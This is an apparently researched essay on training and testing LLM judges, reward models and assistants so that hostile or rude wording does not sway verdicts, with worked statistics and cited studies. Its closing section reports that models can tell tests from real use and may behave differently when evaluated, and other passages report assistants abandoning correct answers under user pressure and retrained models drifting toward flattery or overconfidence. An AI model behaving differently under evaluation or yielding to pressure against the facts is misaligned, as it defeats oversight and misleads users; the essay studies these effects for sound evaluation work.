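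Some users want rough language. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides a default against swearing. Anthropic's honesty norms also allow this. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz mentions the category of "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or another character. A programmer can therefore ask for a savage review and get one full of insults that nobody takes as sincere, but it should list the same bugs that a polite programmer's review would.

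## How tone invariance could be trained

The studies below tested their remedies on irrelevant features other than tone, such as length, wording and hedging. None trained a judge or a reward model on matched pairs of civil and hostile text, so the case for using these remedies against a tone penalty is indirect. The remedies that are easiest to apply change only what happens just before a verdict, while the more thorough ones change what a reward model learns.

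### Instructions and rubrics

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge in its prompt to ignore tone, but there is little evidence that this works. In the work on profanity mentioned earlier, models stayed biased against swearing even when told to judge only the content. Gao and colleagues recommend instructions to ignore style but didn't test any.

They compared a detailed rubric with a one-line request for a score, and concluded that the penalty on biased answers stays about the same under both. Their figures don't support this well. GPT-4o scored answers from two models, one trained on clean answers and the other on biased answers. The clean model led by about 0.4 points on each of three question sets with the one-line prompt, but by 0.24, 0.81 and 1.17 points with the rubric.

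Gao and colleagues also suggest a panel of different judges. A panel cancels out biases that differ between judges but keeps the ones they share. All five 2026 judges in the CALM rerun usually turned against the better answer when it was angry, so a vote among them would probably have gone against it too.

A rubric can also include separate scores, one for whether the loop skips an element and one for whether the comment is insulting. Getting each score in its own call is safer, because a judge that writes both together may let the insult lower both. This doubles the number of calls, and the judge still reads the insult while it checks the loop.

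*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics on small Qwen 3 models, though not for tone. It used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 84% to 95% on safety questions but only from 77% to 79% on reasoning questions. A developer can write a policy into a rubric, such as when a refusal is appropriate, but the judge still has to find the error in a program itself. Whether tone should count is a question of policy, so a rubric suits that part of the problem.

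### Solving the problem before the verdict

A judge can write down its own answer before it sees anyone else's, so that the insult can't affect that answer. It would first read the code and write down what the loop does with a list of five, then read the reviewer's comment and compare.

Jayarao and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the judge a reference answer from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 77% to 86%, using about one and a half times as much computing. If the reference is wrong, however, the judge may reject a correct answer for disagreeing with it. The method also helps little with questions that have no single right answer.

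They mainly compared judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict with judges that don't. Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three model sizes and took roughly twice the computing. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised the largest model's accuracy by only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computing.

Reasoning also made the largest model's verdicts steadier. The table gives the percentage that stayed the same after each change.

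| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Answer attributed to a named model or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic label on an answer's author | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about an answer's author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

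The average rose from 85% to 91%, but tone was not among the biases tested. Lengthening an answer is the only change in the table that rewrites it, as changing its tone would, and lengthening affected the judge most in both modes.

A judge that reasons before its verdict may still reason about the wrong thing. In the "laughter" case from CALM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a comparison first and used it to explain why the confrontational answer should lose. A judge will probably be fairer to the rude reviewer if it works through the loop, but it may be less fair if it reasons about how users might feel about the word "idiotic".

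### Rewriting in a neutral tone

One model can remove insults from a text before the judge reads it, so that the judge can't penalise them. For example, it can rewrite "this is idiotic, your loop skips the last element" as "The loop skips the last element". If conduct matters too, a separate check can read the original. Rewriting adds one model call for each text.

The main danger is that the rewriter changes the claim. It may drop a detail or remove a hedge such as "I think". It may also correct a mistake, so that the judge approves a claim the reviewer never made. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that paraphrases in training data can likewise change the substance of an answer by accident.

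Rewriting also leaves traces of the rewriter's own style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of jargon, for example, they have a model add jargon to an answer and then rewrite the result without it. They then compare the two rewrites, which both carry the rewriter's style. A system that neutralises tone should likewise rewrite every comment, including the civil ones. Otherwise the judge would see rude reviewers' comments in the rewriter's style and everyone else's in their own, and might treat the two differently.

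Another option is to score several rewordings and average the results. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests this on reward models that use images to score how well a recorded trajectory fits a written instruction. Averaging over five rewordings of the instruction made the scores steadier but not fully consistent, and each prediction took several queries.

### Matched pairs in the training data

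Developers can change a reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some biases of Skywork reward models to this data. When only one of two answers used a list format, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so training on those choices pushed the models toward rewarding lists in general.

To fix this, they took answers with an exaggerated feature, such as vagueness or flattery, labeled them as worse than the plain versions, and trained the reward model further on these pairs. Across five features, the model's disagreement with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often the model and the raters chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

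Copying this recipe for tone would be a mistake. Marking vague answers as worse is reasonable because vagueness is a fault, but if every training pair marked the rude answer as better, the model would learn to reward rudeness. The developer needs four versions of each answer (correct or wrong, polite or rude), paired in several ways.

| Pair | Label | What the model could learn from this kind of pair alone |
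|---|---|---|
| Rude and correct, polite and wrong | First is better | Reward rudeness |
| Polite and correct, rude and wrong | First is better | Reward courtesy |
| Correct and wrong, same tone | First is better | Reward correctness, and keep any existing tone bias |
| Polite and rude, equally correct | Tie | Give every answer the same score |

The first two kinds balance each other. Suppose correctness adds c points to the reward and courtesy adds m. The rude correct answer then leads the polite wrong one by c − m, and the polite correct answer leads the rude wrong one by c + m. If the data contains equal numbers of both, the loss is

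−log sigmoid(c − m) − log sigmoid(c + m)

For any given c, this is smallest when m = 0, so the model does best by ignoring tone.

Srivastava and colleagues combine pairs of answers that differ in quality with pairs that should tie. They ask a language model which qualities matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy, and have it write a version that is better or worse in just one of them. To make ties, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. If someone asks how long to bake bread, a polite comment about a loop and a rude one are equally useless, so a reward model should score them the same. Making ties this way doesn't require rewriting anything in a new tone.

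With a 9-billion-parameter model, their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, and accuracy on safety questions by nearly 10 points. With the unrelated-question trick, however, a reward model could learn to ignore courtesy in off-topic answers but still reward it in relevant ones, so a developer should include ties between relevant answers too.

Raters could also say why they preferred an answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses short reasons such as "avoids collisions" to train reward models for agents' behaviour. The method turns each reason into a direction in the model's internal space and trains the model to score behaviour along that direction, giving less weight to everything else. Accuracy improved by a factor of up to 1.5 when misleading patterns in the training data no longer held. For code reviews,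 the reason might be "names the right line". The method would fail if raters wrote "more helpful" when they meant "nicer", or didn't know that tone had swayed them.

### A penalty in the loss

A developer can also penalise a reward model directly for scoring two versions of the same answer differently. For a question q, a chosen answer a₁, a rejected answer a₂ and a version t(a) of an answer in another tone, the loss would be

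L = −log sigmoid(r(q, a₁) − r(q, a₂)) + α (r(q, a) − r(q, t(a)))²

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second is the invariance penalty, which is zero when both tones get the same reward. Because the gap is squared, a 2-point gap is penalized four times as much as a 1-point gap. The weight α sets how much invariance matters compared with fitting the preferences. Without the first term, the model could bring the penalty to zero by giving every answer the same score.

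In the earlier example, raters chose the polite answer in 79% of otherwise equal pairs, so polite answers scored 1.3 points higher under the reward model. With one penalty pair per such comparison, the best value of m satisfies sigmoid(m) + 2αm = 0.79.

| α | Points for courtesy | Polite answer beats an equally correct rude one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 53% |
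| 10 | 0.01 | 50% |

Correctness was worth 1.0 points in that example, so even α = 0.1 would make the rude correct answer outscore the polite wrong one.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with this kind of penalty, using paraphrases instead of changes of tone. Their training data had numerical ratings, so their first term was the squared error in predicting a rating. They set α to 10. They then tested the model on RewardBench and on versions of the same items with alterations such as typos, extra punctuation and translation into Spanish and back. The table gives accuracy in percent.

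| Questions | Original items, standard training | Original items, with penalty | Altered items, standard training | Altered items, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty made the model steadier everywhere, including against changes it had not seen in training. But the model lost 2 to 6 points on the original items, and on safety questions it did worse on both versions. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings helped less. When the models selected the best of 64 answers, another language model preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons.

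A reward model can also reduce its penalty for hostility by shrinking all its rewards, which narrows the gap between correct and wrong answers too. A policy trained on it would then move less from its starting point unless the developer adjusted β, the weight on staying close to that point. The developer could detect the shrinkage by comparing the spread of rewards before and after the reward model is trained for tone invariance.

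Some methods penalise the correlation between reward and tone over a whole batch of answers, so they don't need matched pairs. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply such a penalty to several features at once, using a language model to score those that are hard to count. On the RM-Bench benchmark, their reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. But on the benchmark's hardest pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the model picked the correct answer only 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a Skywork model without the penalty.

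A near-zero correlation between politeness and reward across many questions can hide a tone preference between two answers to the same question. Zero is also the wrong target if polite answers in the data are correct more often, because a good reward model would then score them higher on average, and forcing the correlation to zero would penalize politeness. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both answers have the same content.

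### Correcting a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected biases in reward models without retraining them. For hedging, they ran a reward model on answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and recorded its final internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. The average difference between the two groups, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. When the model scores a new answer with activations h, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

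h′ = h − (p · h) p

This needs few labelled examples and little computing power, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

Besides the bias against hedging, the method reduced biases involving length and the position of an answer in a list. When Fein and colleagues corrected all three, average accuracy on a benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. They argue that the method can't correct a preference for particular models' writing styles, just as it failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user.

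Subtracting the direction for a style may also remove some of the quality signal, because the style and quality directions may overlap. If they have a cosine of 0.8, where 1 would mean they were identical, the subtraction removes 64% (0.8²) of the quality signal. A single direction is also too simple if the meaning of a style depends on the context, as when swearing is abusive in one conversation and friendly in another.

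Their results on stated confidence show a milder version of this problem. In one Skywork model, the correlation between the confidence label it rewarded and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after full correction. In another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. The second model's preference for confident labels had apparently contained some real information, which the correction removed.

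Nobody has tried this on hostility. A stock insult at the start of an answer might be as easy to isolate as a stock hedge, but contempt that runs through a whole explanation seems more likely to be hard to isolate, like style.

Even a successful correction to a reward model can harm the model it is used to train. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Average answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both shifts.

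Shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models already tend to favour confident wording. If a developer removes the reward for courtesy, the newly trained model might similarly become flattering or overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, so the developer has to examine what the new model writes.

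### Rewards from tests and proofs

Tone can't affect a reward that comes from running code. A program that passes its tests gets the same reward whether its comments are cheerful or full of insults. A proof checker likewise accepts or rejects a formal proof regardless of the prose around it.

These rewards are only as accurate as the checks they rely on. If no test covers the last element of the list, the faulty loop passes and the rude reviewer appears wrong. Many disputes have no such check, including the complaint about the thrown parcel and most questions about whether advice is wise.

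Developers could use tasks with checkable answers to train judges for tasks without them. A program could insert bugs into working code, and a language model could write comments that report either a real bug or an imaginary one, each in a civil and a hostile version. Developers would reward the judge when its verdict matched the test results. Because every comment would appear in both tones, tone wouldn't indicate whether the bug was real, and relying on it could only reduce the judge's reward.

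The same comments could train an assistant to deal with rude users. The developer would present each comment as a user's objection and reward the assistant if its final code passed the tests. This would discourage the assistant from dismissing real bugs and from giving in to complaints about imaginary ones. An invariance penalty on answers doesn't do this, because the user's words are part of the prompt.

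It is unclear how far such training would carry over to disputes where nobody can check the answer. Wu and colleagues' results give some hope, because training their reward model on general conversations also made it steadier on code and arithmetic.

### Keeping replies civil

A reward model that ignores tone is useful for judging claims, but using it to train an assistant's replies could produce a rude assistant. The risk depends on how rude the starting model is. If the civil and rude versions of an answer earn the same reward, training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, e^(r/β), so the ratio between them stays what it was in the starting model.

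Rudeness can still increase if correct answers are rude more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers to hard questions are correct, and 10% of the correct answers are rude but only 2% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the model learned from blunt experts on programming forums. Then 6% of all its answers are rude. If training makes nearly all its answers correct but doesn't change how often correct answers are rude, about 10% will be rude.

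Developers can train tone invariance by scoring correctness and manner separately. Let C be a correctness score that ignores tone and M a score for manner, each from 0 to 1. The developer uses C alone to judge a user's objection or a code review, and C + 0.2M to train replies.

| Reply | C | M | Reward for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and civil | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Correct and rude | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
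| Wrong and civil | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Courtesy raises a reply's reward, but not enough to put a wrong reply above a correct one. With β at 0.1, the 0.2 points for courtesy still multiply the odds that a correct reply is civil rather than rude by e², or about 7.4. In the example, the share of correct replies that are rude would fall from 10% to about 1.5%.

When correctness comes in degrees, a weight of 0.2 can allow the same reversals as the blended score, so the weight has to be smaller than any difference in correctness that matters.

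Some reward models already produce several scores. Wu and colleagues used data with ratings of each answer on five qualities, and their model predicts all five before combining them into one number. But if raters marked answers as more correct because they were polite, the correctness score will also reward politeness. The matched pairs and the invariance penalty are therefore still necessary, but they should apply only to the correctness score.

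## How to test for tone invariance

A developer can test a judge for tone invariance by giving it correct and incorrect claims, each in a neutral and a hostile version. If the test included only correct claims and the judge rejected more of the hostile ones, the developer couldn't tell whether hostility made the judge worse at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones or just made it stricter. None of the experiments on angry answers described earlier covered all four combinations.

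### Building the set of claims

The tester needs claims whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Code review comments are suitable because running the program shows whether a reported bug is real. A tester could collect 300 comments that report a real bug and 300 that report an imaginary one. The tester should ask the judge only whether each comment is correct, since a judge asked to pick the better reply, as in CALM, can reasonably consider manner.

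Each comment appears in both tones. Otherwise, the hostile comments might concern harder bugs, and the tester would mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of tone.

Each tone also needs several wordings, so that the effect of one odd phrase isn't mistaken for an effect of tone. Zhang and Li used three wordings for each level of politeness in the instructions to their judges. One deferential wording lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human assessors from 0.45 to 0.27, although a politeness classifier rated it the same as the other two. Anyone testing only that wording would have concluded that deference harms this judge. Huang and Zhang also found that rewording one mild objection changed its effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by 20 points.

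A language model will probably write the hostile versions, and it may change the claim, for example from "skips the last element" to "skips elements". People who don't know the purpose of the test should read each version separately and write down the claim it contains. The tester then discards any pair whose claims differ. Checking the pairs with one model is not enough, because the two models that checked Priest's rewritten complaints rarely flagged the same ones.

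Rewriting also makes small changes that a reader may not notice. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect the reward, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made it look as if an opening vowel lowered the reward. When GPT-4o rewrote the same review again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the first rewrites with the second gave an effect near zero, which is correct.

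A tester can use double rewriting, described in the previous section, to compare a hostile version with its neutral rewrite. This works only if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions. If it tends to drop the line number when it adds an insult, the error remains, so people still have to check the content.

An insult also makes a comment longer and adds irrelevant content. In Tu and colleagues' study, harmless but irrelevant opening remarks made judges reject many more answers. The tester should therefore include a third version with a harmless remark of the same length, such as "I'm writing this on the train". If the remark lowers acceptance as much as the insult does, hostility is probably not the cause.

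The tester must also confirm that the hostile versions are hostile, because a test whose rewrites are too mild could miss a real penalty. An automatic rater can help. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents that play social-deduction games, a model's politeness labels matched the researchers' on 91% of 43 rewritten messages, but its accuracy was only 70% on a separate set of feedback about people's performances. In that set, it recognised all 31 blunt criticisms but only 1 of the 14 that were hinted at. Such a rater should be good enough for open insults such as "this is idiotic", but people should check sarcasm such as "brilliant work, as ever".

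### Measuring ordinary inconsistency

The judge should see every text at least twice, so that the tester doesn't mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of tone. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) did this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judges, whose instructions they reworded without changing the meaning. Like Lukassen and colleagues, they calculated how much the change reduced each judge's agreement with itself by subtracting its agreement after the change from its agreement when nothing had changed.

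On factual questions, a Claude Haiku judge always gave the same verdict when the prompt was repeated and did so 95.6% of the time when the prompt was reworded, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. When the judge rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the drop was 20.6 percentage points.

The subtraction is misleading for a very inconsistent judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 67% of the time when the prompt was repeated, and rewording the prompt lowered agreement by only about 5 more points. It had less agreement to lose than Claude Haiku, so it looks steadier. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from judges that repeat their own ratings less than 90% of the time, and a tone test should have a similar rule.

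A judge's verdict can also stay the same across tones because the judge ignores the comment. A good test therefore includes changes that should alter the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this for judges that apply a safety policy. When the policy became more lenient, its four judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. In a tone test, the tester could change the correct comment "this is idiotic, your loop skips the last element" to the incorrect "this is idiotic, your loop skips the first element" and check that the judge no longer accepts it.

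### Strictness and discrimination

Suppose the test gives these acceptance rates:

| Comments | Accepted when neutral | Accepted when hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 75% |
| Incorrect | 20% | 8% |

Hostility makes the judge reject more correct comments, which is a tone penalty, but it also makes the judge reject more incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 83.5%. If nine in ten comments were correct, accuracy would fall from 89% to 77%. If only one in ten were correct, it would rise from 81% to 90%, and hostility would appear to improve the judge. Accuracy therefore depends too much on the mix of correct and incorrect comments to measure the effect of tone.

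Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two things that could have changed. It treats the judge as if it gave each comment a score for how convincing it is and accepted every comment above some threshold. The scores of correct and incorrect comments form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Strictness, written c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. If H is the share of correct comments the judge accepts and F is the share of incorrect ones,

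d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Hostile | 0.67 | −1.41 | 2.08 | +0.37 |

The threshold rose by about 0.59 standard deviations, while discrimination (d′) fell by only 0.04, so hostility made this judge stricter but barely worse at telling correct comments from incorrect ones. If it had accepted 75% of the correct hostile comments and 30% of the incorrect ones, d′ would have dropped to 1.20, and the judge would have become clearly worse at telling them apart.

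If the judge only became stricter, a developer can restore most of the lost correct reports by lowering the threshold for hostile comments. Until then, the judge still does harm by rejecting 45 more of the 300 correct reports. If the judge instead became worse at telling correct reports from incorrect ones, no threshold will fix the problem.

These formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread, which may be wrong for language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested how well the probabilities that three small models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The spread for wrong answers was always smaller, at 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for right answers.

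Suppose the ratio for our judge is 0.6. If hostility only made it stricter, so that it accepted 8% of incorrect comments instead of 20%, it should still accept 83% of the correct ones. Accepting only 75% would mean it had lost some discrimination too. With equal spreads, the expected figure is 76%, which is why the loss looked negligible. A tester can avoid both assumptions by having the judge score each comment from 1 to 10, then plotting the acceptance rate for correct comments against the rate for incorrect ones at every possible threshold. This gives one curve for neutral comments and another for hostile ones. If only strictness changed, the two curves will coincide.

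### Using the matched pairs

The acceptance rates don't show what happened to each comment. For the 300 correct ones, the counts might be:

| | Accepted when hostile | Rejected when hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when neutral | 216 | 54 |
| Rejected when neutral | 9 | 21 |

McNemar's test uses only the 63 comments on which the verdict changed. If tone made no difference, about as many comments would gain acceptance as lose it. The test statistic is

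(54 − 9)² / (54 + 9) ≈ 32

This statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, and 32 less than once in ten million times. Ordinary inconsistency can't easily explain the result, because it would add to both the 54 and the 9.

McNemar's test counts each comment once. Using three wordings per tone doesn't turn 300 comments into 900 independent ones, so the tester could take the majority verdict for each comment in each tone. To tell whether the judge became stricter or less discerning, the tester still needs the verdicts on the incorrect comments, because a large McNemar statistic doesn't distinguish the two.

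### Strictness in real judges

The closest real example of this analysis is Zhang and Li's study of rude and polite instructions, in which eight judges scored up to 3,498 pairs of search queries and passages at five levels of politeness. Let Δ be the judge's average score under the neutral instruction minus the human assessors' average, and let D be how much another tone changes the judge's average. Zhang and Li define

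A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

If A is negative, the tone has moved the judge's average closer to the assessors', so agreement should rise. DeepSeek V4 Flash started 0.54 points too lenient. A tone that lowered its average by 0.2 points would give an A of −0.2, and agreement should rise. A tone that lowered it by 1.2 points would leave the judge 0.66 points too strict, giving an A of +0.12, and agreement should fall.

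This prediction held fairly well in the seven judges without built-in reasoning, with a correlation of −0.683 between A and the change in agreement. Both quantities come from the judges' scores, so Zhang and Li calculated A on half of the queries and the change in agreement on the other half, then swapped the halves. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Tone had little effect on the quality of the rankings. A common measure of the top ten results, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.011 on average. But the order did change somewhat. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, fell as low as 0.743, which would mean that about one pair in eight swapped places if there were no ties. A change in strictness is therefore a smaller risk for a company that shows users the ten highest-scoring passages than for one that accepts every passage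 scoring at least 2.

Zhang and Li acknowledge that they found an association but did not establish the mechanism. They used only one politeness classifier and three wordings per level, and they did not specify how much a ranking could change and still count as safe. Because their rude wording also discouraged explanations, a cleaner test would compare "Score this passage" with "Score this passage, you useless machine".

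### Testing an assistant in conversation

In a test of an assistant, the user should be right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. If the user is always wrong, as in Nikeghbal and colleagues' test, a stubborn assistant scores well, and if the user is always right, an assistant that gives in scores well. When the test includes both, stubbornness shows up as rejected corrections and giving in as accepted mistakes. The formulas for d′ and c also apply here, with H as the share of right objections that the assistant accepts and F as the share of wrong objections that it accepts.

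The tester can keep the message the same and change only the code, so that "This is idiotic, your loop skips the last element" is right about one loop and wrong about another. To measure the effect of tone, the tester can compare the results with those for a neutral version of the message. Each message should contain a reason, because the experiments on insulting users described earlier used insults alone.

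To get enough wrong first answers, the tester can write them into the conversation as if the assistant had given them. Huang and Zhang did this with moral verdicts and found that models abandoned the planted verdicts about 9 percentage points more often than their own comparable ones, even when the user didn't object. The tester therefore also needs control replays in which the user doesn't object to the planted answer.

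*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) measured how often nine models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones when told that experts or most people favoured an answer. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers when the claim supported the right answer, and abandoned 6.4% of its right answers when the claim supported a wrong one. The rates for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were 54.5% and 25.1%. Kim and Flanigan divide the first rate by the second, which gives a ratio above 3 for GPT-4o and a little above 2 for Mistral. But d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes good advice from bad separately from how readily it changes its answer, is 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for Mistral. By that measure, GPT-4o was no better at distinguishing good advice from bad, and its higher ratio mostly reflects how rarely it changed its answer.

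On moral questions, the nine models followed good and bad advice equally often, at about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell which direction the pressure comes from, but the models' first answers matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. A model can't favour corrections that agree with labels it can't work out, so a tone test should use questions the assistant can answer correctly if it checks.

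Questions with many possible answers make it hard to compare how often a model abandons right answers with how often it corrects wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback but reached the right answer in only 12.5% and 14% of the cases where they had been wrong. The paper notes that the first pair of rates isn't directly comparable with the second, because there are many ways to leave a right answer and only one way to reach it. Asking whether the loop skips an element avoids this problem because there are only two possible answers.

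*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has a useful way to separate a user's influence from that of evidence. Its benchmark gives the model a text that supports one answer while the user insists on another, and neither is the model's original answer. The final answer shows whether the model followed the evidence, followed the user or kept its original answer. A tone test should use true evidence, though. The benchmark's evidence is deliberately false, so a model that keeps a true answer counts as stubborn.

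Longer tests often use another model to play the user, and that model may object more often when the assistant is wrong. In an exploratory analysis in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), a simulated user objected 16% to 21% of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 49% to 58% of the time when it was incorrect. Real users' objections depended more on whether the assistant had disagreed with them. A simulated angry user might therefore be right too often, which would make giving in look like good judgment. The tester should decide in advance which position the simulated user will defend.

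An even split is good for measurement, but real users may be right more or less often. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for the effect on accuracy when a user challenges every answer. If a is the assistant's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects (not the c for strictness), then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenges help only if the model's initial accuracy, a, is below the break-even point, c / (c + k). For the small model Qwen3-4B, the break-even point was 93.2% on one set of science questions, and its initial accuracy was 85.9%, so challenges helped. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost an estimated 1.2 points of accuracy, though that loss could be due to chance. A developer can calculate the change in accuracy separately for neutral and hostile challenges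 to see how a tone penalty would affect accuracy in use.

### Setting a pass mark

The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference between tones is acceptable, and pass the judge only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real one.

Suppose the limit is 3 points in the acceptance of correct comments. The judge in the worked example accepts 15 points fewer when they are hostile, with an interval from about 10 to 20, so it clearly fails. Suppose a second judge has no tone penalty but changes 6% of its verdicts at random, equally in both directions. With 300 pairs, its interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the measured difference, so it would fail if that difference were even 1 point. With 1,000 pairs, the interval extends only 1.5 points. Three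 hundred pairs are therefore enough to detect a large penalty but too few to rule one out reliably.

The difference in discrimination is also uncertain. With 300 correct and 300 incorrect comments, the difference of 0.04 in d′ has a margin of error of roughly 0.36, or somewhat less if the analysis accounts for the matching. The judge in the example could therefore have lost more discrimination than it seems.

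In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of 2 points as practically meaningful. They also calculated the smallest effect that each result could reliably have detected. In 36 of the 87 results they considered stable enough to read, the estimated effect was below that minimum, so they call those results uninformative rather than evidence of no effect. They acknowledge setting two of their accuracy thresholds after the accuracy figures were available, and they don't use those thresholds as confirmatory tests.

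The right limit depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a company receives 10,000 correct but hostile bug reports a year, then with a penalty of 3 points it loses 300 of them. That may be tolerable for typos but not for security holes. A pass should also require a minimum d′, since a judge that accepts everything has no tone penalty. The tester should also report the penalties for swearing, contempt and sarcasm separately, because a good average could hide a large penalty for one of them.

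### When a model recognises the test

A judge or assistant may pass a test and still treat hostile people unfairly in real use, because it can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

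In both studies, researchers asked the models directly, so the results show what models can recognise but not whether they act on it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal signs of test awareness changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

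A model's ability to recognize tests is a particular problem for a tone test if one tone looks more artificial than the other. Li and colleagues asked models about signs of a real conversation, including spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone. An angry comment might therefore look more real than the neutral version, which could cause a difference in verdicts. The tester can check by asking the model to classify both versions as tests or real conversations. If it classifies 90% of the neutral comments as tests but only 60% of the hostile ones, the comparison is unreliable.

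Williams and colleagues' remedy is to replay real conversations up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. The replays also gave useful forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release, though one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

A developer could find real conversations in which an angry user made a checkable claim, rewrite the user's last message in a neutral tone, and compare the replies to both versions. Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from WildChat.

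Realistic tasks help even if the model still suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that suspicion caused by the task itself should also arise when the model meets the same task in real use, so it distorts the comparison less. A company can also keep checking after release by having people review random samples of the hostile and neutral bug reports that its judge rejected.
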